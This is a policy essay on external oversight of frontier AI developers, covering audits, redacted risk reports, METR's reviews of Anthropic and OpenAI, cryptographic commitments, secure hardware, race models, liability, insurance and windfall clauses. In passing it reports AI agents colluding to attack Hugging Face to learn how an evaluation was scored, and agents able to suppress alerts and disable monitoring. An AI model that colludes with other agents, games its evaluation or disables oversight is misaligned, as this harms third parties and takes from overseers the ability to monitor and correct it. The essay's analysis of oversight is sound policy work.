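An auditor needs a standard to turn observations into findings. Accountants have detailed rules on how a company must record its sales, but AI auditors have few comparable rules. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims about this that an auditor could confirm or refute. An AI audit therefore often ends in an expert's judgement instead of a pass or a fail.

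Before an audit report is published, the company can usually remove secrets from it and sometimes block it entirely. Afterwards, someone has to decide what the company must fix and by when, then check that it has. Without this step, an audit can still inform people, but the company decides what to do about the findings. Under the voluntary White House Accord, for example, companies have agreed to hire auditors, but the Accord gives those auditors no power to stop a release.

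### Who pays, who chooses and who cuts

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, some auditors were randomly assigned to factories, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might repeat their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much payment alone mattered. Judging an AI model is also harder than measuring smoke, which probably makes it easier for an auditor to favor a client.

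Letting companies choose which review to publish can distort the results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each of three auditors has an independent 50% chance of accepting a doubtful safety argument. A company that can consult all three and publish whichever review it prefers has an 88% chance of getting at least one favourable review. This would be easy to prevent by requiring companies to name every auditor before the work starts.

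Control over the public text also affects what outsiders learn. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. The public sentence fairly summarized the company's best guess, but omitted how close that guess was to two and how unsure the company was.

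Rules about redaction also do not cover evidence that a company leaves out of its report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerned Anthropic's February Risk Report, which relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that readers could not see. Because Anthropic had summarised this evidence instead of redacting it, METR had no specific redactions to comment on and did not review whether leaving the material out was appropriate.

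### Anthropic's rules for outside review

The table sets out when and how Anthropic must submit a Risk Report to outsiders under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| When must there be a full review? | When the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk |
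| Who chooses the reviewer? | Anthropic, after consulting its board |
| Who approves the choice? | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Who is ruled out? | Organisations with a financial interest in Anthropic, and individuals with such an interest or with family, romantic or household ties to its staff |
| What does the reviewer see? | The Risk Report, with only the cuts that are legally necessary |
| How long does it take? | Anthropic sends the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for published comments within 30 days |
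| What can the reviewer publish? | Anything but confidential information, including criticism of the redactions and of Anthropic's conduct |

Anthropic set up the Trust so that people without a financial stake in the company would choose some of its directors. According to Anthropic's change log, the Trust gained the power to approve reviewers and request further reviews only in April 2026. This is a safeguard against the company picking a friendly auditor, though the Trust can only accept or reject reviewers Anthropic proposes.

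Anthropic must also show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who may notice if the public version is misleading. The reviewer must say whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's. It is harder for a company to redact an embarrassing page without good reason when an outsider who has read the page can say the redaction was unjustified.

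Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold for a compulsory review. In November it told investors that it had met the threshold, but that statement rested partly on future models, so it could still argue that no single model yet requires a full review.

The timing of the outside review is also weak. The chief executive and another senior officer approve the Risk Report, and with it any plans to release a model, before the report goes to the board, and the review may take another month. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust look at the report. The review rules do not oblige Anthropic to change its plans if the reviewer disagrees. The reviewer is entitled to the report but not to the data behind it. This is a serious gap because, as GovAI notes, Risk Reports still largely rely on self-reporting.

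Anthropic has gone beyond these rules. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access like an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site, reports that the team's six members use company hardware and nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Days later, Jurkovic and colleagues published their review under the older terms, which allowed Anthropic to veto it or cut any part. Anthropic cut nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments.

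### What METR's visits revealed and changed

After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety research group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice because the data they first saw was too limited. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had contacted each other and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Outsiders could hardly have established this from the damage at Hugging Face, because the evidence was in OpenAI's records of what the agents had written and done.

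Rein and Kaufman studied OpenAI's monitoring for three weeks. They gave the company a 61-page internal report and later published a shorter account. They found that when the study began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI says it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI also says it has patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR had not checked this by the time it published, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026). It is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to METR's visit, since OpenAI was already changing the system when the visit began. A second visit would show whether the repairs work.

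Outside scrutiny of Anthropic has mainly changed what the public can conclude. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the automated research section of the company's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

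METR then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from August to October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). From interviews and internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though any figure from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood contractor who had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, had predicted no more than 1.3 times. Access that changes the minds of well-informed sceptics has probably revealed something that public evidence did not.

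### Proving that a report has not changed

In 2020, Miles Brundage and colleagues asked how AI developers could make claims that others can check. Besides audits, they recommended technical tools such as records of how a company built a system, secure chips and precise measurement of computing power. These tools can reduce the need to trust auditors.

The simplest is the cryptographic fingerprint, which Anthropic used for the unfixed flaws found by Mythos Preview. It lets a company commit to a test report now and reveal it later:

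1. The company finishes the report and adds a long random number at the end.
2. It puts the file through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string. A common one, SHA-256, produces 64 characters.
3. It publishes the string somewhere that records the date.
4. Later it releases the report and the random number. Anyone can apply the same formula and see whether the string matches.

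If the company has altered even a comma, the string will be completely different. To cheat, it would need two reports that produce the same string. Finding such a pair by brute force takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or some ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second. The random number prevents rivals from guessing the report. Without it, if the report were only a score from 0 to 100, a rival could compute all 101 possible strings and see which one matched.

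A match proves that this exact report existed on that date. It doesn't prove that the report is true, that the company tested the model it later released, or that it wrote only one report. A company could publish fingerprints of ten reports and later reveal only the most flattering one, or none.

Regulators could close part of this gap by requiring one numbered fingerprint for every test a company must run. A company with a bad score could then no longer pass for one that had run no test, as it can in Dye's model. An outside tester could also confirm the fingerprint before the company knew how the public would react.

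A company can combine the fingerprints of 1,000 incident reports into one. It can later prove that a particular report was among them by releasing that report with ten other fingerprints, while the remaining reports stay secret. If a whistleblower described an incident, an investigator could ask the company to prove that it had recorded the incident.

### Secure chips and zero-knowledge proofs

Secure hardware could tie a report to the model it describes. Some chips run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner should not be able to read, and produce a signed record of which program ran on which data. An auditor could load secret test questions into the sealed area, the company could load its secret model, and only the score would come out. This would prevent the company from training its model on the questions and the auditor from copying the model. In 2024 the non-profit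 OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and the British AI Security Institute, using an old public model in place of a secret one.

Nvidia already sells AI chips with a sealed mode. But in 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to such a system could use equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the keys that sign its records. This is a serious weakness in an audit, because the developer being audited may own the building that houses the system and so have physical access to it.

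A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. For example, a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. His friend wants to prove that they differ without telling him which is red. He puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and she says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be about one in a million.

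A developer could likewise prove that the model matching a published fingerprint got a stated score on a test, without showing anyone the model. But such proofs are slow to produce. A system called zkLLM, published in 2024, needed almost 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving the results of a 1,000-question test would take about ten days, and the leading models are probably far larger.

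| Method | What it can prove | What it leaves open | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | The report has not changed since a given date | Whether the report is true, or the only one | Ready, and already in use |
| Secure hardware | A given program ran on given data | Whether the owner tampered with the chip | On sale, but not yet dependable against its owner |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A particular model produced a given result | Whether the company uses that model in practice | Demonstrated on smaller models, too slow for routine tests of the largest |

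None of these methods can tell whether the test was a good one.

A joint pause is harder to verify, because each developer has to prove that it is not training a larger model. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training, so that inspectors could examine a random sample of chips. If 3% of a company's chips were secretly training a model and inspectors checked 100 chips, they would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of those involved. This works only if the inspectors know about every chip the company uses, but the company could rent more abroad.

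### Secrets the public has to take on trust

Confidential oversight still requires most people to trust those who have seen the evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that evidence about risk should be public because researchers can't develop safety standards from judgements they can't examine.

METR's November study shows the difficulty. Readers can see that Anthropic's benchmark scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR was able to list the kinds of evidence Anthropic had removed and say which of METR's conclusions depended on them, which is much better than leaving the gaps unexplained. But both METR's and Anthropic's researchers found that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and other scientists might have helped to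 interpret it if they had seen it. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the study at all, and suggests that Congress should demand the full version.

The overseer may also come to see things as the company does. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that it has no authority the company cannot take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside.

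Amodei has compared evaluators inside AI companies to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Those supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks. Even so, David Beim of Columbia Business School, who reviewed bank supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2009, found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks before the financial crisis.

METR's record so far doesn't suggest that Anthropic has captured it. METR criticised the company publicly in May and received more access afterwards. But no METR finding is publicly known to have stopped a major launch, so it is unclear how a company would react to one that did. METR also said in 2025 that its methods at the time would not hold up if a developer tried to game a review.

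An auditor that holds several companies' secrets is also an attractive target. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes they reached no sensitive information but treated both incidents as near misses.

Some of these weaknesses have fairly simple remedies. A law could guarantee auditors access, so that a company couldn't cut them off for criticizing it, and a levy on all developers could pay them, as the central fund paid auditors in Gujarat. Secrecy could also have a time limit, with an auditor publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its full report at once and the report itself two years later, when most of the training methods in it would be out of date. Instructions for building a weapon, or unfixed flaws, would have to stay secret longer.

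## Liability, insurance, purchasing and profit sharing

Even if an auditor discovers that a developer is cutting corners, the developer may still earn more that way than by being careful. Courts, insurers and large customers can make carelessness more expensive, and under an agreement to share profits, a developer can lose less money by showing restraint. How much these measures need to change a developer's incentives depends on how dangerous the shortcuts are.

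### How much risk makes caution pay

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a race to a breakthrough that takes a fixed number of steps. Safe developers pay for precautions at every step. Unsafe developers skip them and move *s* times as fast, but with probability *p* they suffer a disaster that wipes out their earnings. Whoever finishes first wins a large prize, and developers who tie share it. A third type starts safe, then copies its rival's last move. The model is evolutionary, so developers imitate whichever strategy earns more.

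In the table, unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and have a 50% chance of disaster. The prize is worth 100 for each step of a race at normal speed. The figures leave out the cost of precautions and the income from sales along the way, which are small by comparison.

| Average earnings per step | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 50 | 0 |
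| Unsafe developer | 75 | 37.5 |

Each developer does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, but both would earn more if both were safe than if both were unsafe. The harder version of the two-company game had the same structure.

In general, two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones if

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

But safe behaviour spreads only if it also earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires

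*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, the risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers are careful without rules. Between the thresholds, they race even though all would earn more by being careful, so penalties for unsafe development help. Below 33%, they consider the extra speed worth the risk, and penalties would only slow progress. With more than two developers, the upper threshold rises because at least one is likely to be unsafe and win.

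Developers who skip precautions may also lose a step's sales if someone finds out. This hardly matters in a short race, where the prize is worth far more than the sales, but in a very long race sales matter more than the prize. If sales are worth 4 a step, precautions cost 1 and the chance of discovery is 50%, precautions spread among developers however small the risk of disaster. When that risk is below a third, this level of monitoring leaves developers poorer than if they had all skipped precautions.

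In the model in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), careful developers can punish careless ones, for instance by reporting them or refusing to share knowledge, and can reward other careful developers by lending them staff or expertise. Either action slows down the developer that takes it. If a reward adds 1 to a careful rival's speed and slows the giver by 0.25, the upper threshold falls from 78% to 61%. But a careful developer does better still by accepting such help and giving none, so few would offer it.

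Punishment reduces unsafe behaviour over a wider range of costs than rewards do, but it can also do so when the risk is low enough for speed to be worthwhile. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when the size of the risk is unknown, and penalties when the risk is clearly high. Rewarding public warnings has a drawback, however, because in Ding's model a warning can prompt a rival to speed up.

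The most serious omission from these models is the effect on everyone except the developers. They measure social welfare by the developers' average earnings, so a 30% chance of disaster can count as acceptable. If each disaster also harmed outsiders by ten times what the developer stood to win, the risk above which caution is better for society would fall from 33% to about 3%.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises such models for assuming that the winner takes all and for neglecting the social setting in which companies work. The original model also assumes that every developer competes with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) found much less unsafe behaviour when a few developers had many competitors and most had only a few. In such an industry, regulators might influence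 all developers through a few companies. Frontier AI is probably closer to the original model, since its few leading developers all compete with each other.

Experimental evidence suggests that raising the risk of a setback may change behaviour less than the formulas predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players were not significantly more careful when the maximum chance of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%. Their opponent's most recent move mattered more. A company with lawyers and accountants may weigh the odds more carefully, but a penalty is likely to work better if it also applies to the company's rivals.

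### How liability rewards care and discourages candour

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one causes, gives a company a financial reason to prevent harm to outsiders. For example, a safeguard that costs $3 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1% prevents $10 million of harm on average, so a company that expects to pay for all its accidents will buy it. If victims win in court only one time in five, the safeguard saves the company only $2 million on average, and the company won't buy it. Liability is also weakest against the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

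Courts often treat a company more harshly if it knew about a danger, which can make staff reluctant to write warnings down. Suppose engineers suspect a flaw with a 5% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, of which victims could recover $200 million. The company's expected payment is $10 million and a repair costs $20 million, so it does not repair the flaw. If a written warning would lead a court to triple the damages, the expected payment rises to $30 million and the company makes the repair. The repair prevents $50 million of expected harm, but the company is $10 million worse off than if nobody had written the warning.

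American courts address a similar problem by generally not accepting a repair made after an accident as proof that the company was negligent, because companies might otherwise avoid making repairs. Warnings written before an accident have no such general protection.

California's suit against OpenAI shows that opponents can use a developer's own words against it. The California Attorney General calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and points out that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The complaint also quotes current and former employees who saw "a meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

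Boone reports that the state's suit also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that AI agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as well as a later OpenAI report that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI published both after the attack, so they are weak evidence of what it knew beforehand. They better support the claim that the danger continues, which matters because the state wants the court to end what it calls a public nuisance. Xinhua describes a public nuisance as interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people.

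Other developers may conclude that they should publish less about their models' faults. But California also accuses OpenAI of concealing incidents and of falsely assuring the public that it tested models under strict control. A developer that had published its warnings and acted on them would be in a stronger position than one that had kept quiet. Lawyers may instead advise companies to make fewer promises about safety, because a court could find those promises misleading.

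Florida has sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT, accusing them of ignoring and suppressing internal safety warnings (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Such a lawsuit gives managers a reason to respond to warnings, but also to discourage staff from sending them.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour reduces a company's liability if the company does something specified in advance, such as disclosing a fault or meeting a standard. For example, a 2018 Ohio law gives companies a defence against some data breach lawsuits if their security programme follows a recognised framework.

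In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the RISE Act, a safe harbour for AI developers that remains a proposal. A developer that published specified documents about its model would escape most civil liability for errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers used the model, unless the developer had been reckless. This would give developers a strong reason to publish, but an injured patient might be able to sue only the doctor, who knows far less about the model and can do little to improve it.

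A company that becomes immune from liability by passing an approved test has no financial reason to fix a danger the test misses, and AI tests go out of date quickly. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by making the immunity expire unless the company passes an updated test. They can also treat a pass as evidence of care that a victim may rebut, instead of granting complete immunity.

Another option is to protect a developer's accident reports while leaving it liable for its conduct. Under a 2005 US law, the safety analyses that hospitals send to approved bodies are confidential, and plaintiffs generally cannot use them in court. The patient's original medical records remain available. A similar rule for AI would let a developer write a frank analysis of an accident without undermining its legal defence, while victims could still obtain the original logs and test results. Companies would be tempted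 to label everything a safety analysis, so courts would have to decide which documents qualify.

### What insurers can ask for

An insurer can refuse to cover a developer that won't share its test results, while a member of the public who asks for them probably won't get them. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) examines four ways in which commercial pressure might improve safety: insurance, audits, purchasing standards and the checks investors make before investing. Its authors don't think markets alone can protect society.

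Their starting point is that uncertainty makes AI less valuable to a buyer. They express this as

risk-adjusted value = *E* − *λσ*

where *E* is the average return the buyer expects, *σ* is how widely the return might vary and *λ* is how much the buyer dislikes risk. If *E* is 10, *σ* is 6 and *λ* is 1, the product is worth 4. Evidence that halves the uncertainty raises its value to 7, even though the average return is the same. A developer with good evidence can therefore charge more, which offsets some of the cost of disclosing it. The formula covers only the buyer's own gains and losses, however, unless someone makes the buyer pay for harm to others.

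Insurers charge more to cover greater risks. Tomei and colleagues describe how owners of commercial buildings installed new roofs and made other improvements after insurers raised premiums in areas prone to natural disasters. Cyber insurers charge less to companies with good security and refuse to cover some with poor security. An insurer that covers AI could ask companies for test results and incident records and charge more to those that withheld them.

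AI is harder to insure than a building, partly because many businesses rely on the same few models. An insurer might have 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million claim. If their accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, costing $100 million. If they all use one model that fails everywhere at once, the insurer instead faces a 1% chance each year of $10 billion in claims. The average cost is the same, but a $10 billion loss could bankrupt the insurer. Insurers could pass some of this risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster happens. Insurers would still struggle to estimate the odds, because models are opaque and the law on who pays is unsettled.

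By late 2026 insurers offered some cover for AI, but not enough to govern frontier developers. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, has since 2025 combined insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard. Established insurers have been more cautious, and standard American policy forms introduced in January 2026 let them exclude generative AI from general liability cover. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle legal claims because insurers were reluctant to offer enough cover. A developer that pays its own claims still has reason to be careful, but no outside underwriter checks its work.

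### What large buyers can ask for

A bank that spends $50 million a year on AI can insist on test results, prompt notice of incidents and the right to send in an auditor, while someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot has to accept the standard terms. Governments can demand these terms for all their agencies at once. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to obtain documents about a language model and its acceptable uses before buying it, as part of a policy against political bias in AI.

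Buyers mostly ask about what affects them. A bank wants to know whether a model will leak its customers' data, and has less reason to ask whether an unreleased model has escaped from a test. The buyer and seller may also keep the answers confidential. Tomei and colleagues therefore want standardised disclosures, which would let customers, insurers and investors compare companies without each negotiating for the same information.

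A powerful customer can push against restraint as well, as the US defence department did in its dispute with Anthropic over military use.

### Promising away extreme profits

Liability and insurance make losing control of a model more expensive. Another approach is to reduce what a company gains by winning the race. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that developers make a binding promise to donate part of their profits if those profits are larger than any company has ever earned. As a rough guide, a windfall means annual profits of at least 1% of the world's economic output. The illustrative schedule works like income tax, with each rate applying only to the profits in its own band.

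| Annual profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper on the idea, gives the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. The company would owe 1% of the $2.4 trillion in the second band and 20% of the $2.3 trillion in the third, a total of about $488 billion a year.

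They estimated that a company signing in 2019 with a 1% chance of such success would face an expected cost of only about $650 million in that year's terms. Their stated assumptions of a 10% discount rate and payments that continue forever seem to give closer to $1 billion, which is still small for a large technology company. If the same company waited until it had a 50% chance of earning those profits within two years, the promise would cost it roughly $2 trillion.

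That is why signing the clause costs a developer least while a windfall is unlikely, and that period is already partly over. Alphabet's pre-tax profit in 2024 was about $120 billion, slightly more than 0.1% of world output, so it would already have owed a little under the schedule. Investors who expect Anthropic to be worth more than $2 trillion will not consider extreme profits unlikely. No frontier developer appears to have signed such a clause.

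Sharing profits might also slow the race. If the winner gets 100 and the loser nothing, each has 100 at stake. If the winner must give half to causes that both companies value equally, only 50 depends on who wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models this effect and finds that it depends on how the donated money is allocated. A company that dislikes the causes its rival would choose still has a reason to race. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* raises the worry that chief executives would race harder if they expected to control the donations. An independent trust could distribute the money instead.

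### Whether the promise would survive

Directors must act in their company's interests, but O'Keefe and colleagues think American law would let them sign the profit-sharing clause. Courts judge the decision by what the directors could expect when they made it, and the expected cost was low. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. Those options later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax, although the whole company had been valued at only $100 million earlier in 2005.

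Investors might still prefer a rival that has not signed. The 2020 report suggests companies could donate shares instead of cash and give new investors a prior claim on the profits. This would make it easier to raise money, but the promise would be worth less as more investors came ahead of the causes it was meant to fund.

It is harder to make a company pay once the windfall arrives. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an analysis of English law, argues that breaking a promise to share the windfall may often be profitable. If a company owed $488 billion a year and saw a 30% chance of being forced to pay, refusing would save it about $340 billion a year on average, before legal fees. If it broke the promise before the windfall, a sceptical judge might consider the profits too speculative to justify large damages. The company could also sell its technology to a firm that had never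 signed, and a court would not undo the sale if the buyer had acted in good faith.

The analysis suggests having a panel of experts estimate the damages, or promising a special class of shares, which a court is more likely to order a company to hand over. Neither is certain to work, and a court might rule that a term fixing enormous damages is an unlawful penalty and strike it down. *England & Wales & Windfalls* adds that a promise of shares is practically impossible if shareholders oppose it and the company's constitution does not already allow it. Shares in the original company would also lose value if it moved its best technology elsewhere.

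The end of OpenAI's profit cap suggests that investors will press to remove a limit once it becomes expensive. A windfall clause would be harder to remove if an independent body held the right to the money and had to approve any restructuring. Even then, the company might be powerful enough to influence the judges and legislators responsible for enforcing it.

A tax would avoid some of these problems because it would not require the company's consent, and elected governments would decide how to spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues accept these advantages but argue that a voluntary clause is easier to introduce now. They also argue that a clause could share the money internationally, whereas a national tax would mainly benefit the country where the company is based.

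### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a more radical promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

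If a developer believed OpenAI's promise, it would have less reason to cut corners near the end of the race, because OpenAI would no longer be trying to overtake it. But OpenAI decides which projects share its values, how careful they are and how close they are to success, and it would be judging a direct competitor just when its investors had most to lose. A rival probably could not enforce the promise in court, since OpenAI made it to nobody in particular and received nothing in return.

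By early December 2026, OpenAI had not announced that any project met the condition. That autumn it had worked with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety while continuing to compete with both. Keeping the promise might break competition law, since one rival would be agreeing to stop competing with another. OpenAI could make the promise more credible by letting an outside body decide when the condition has been met.
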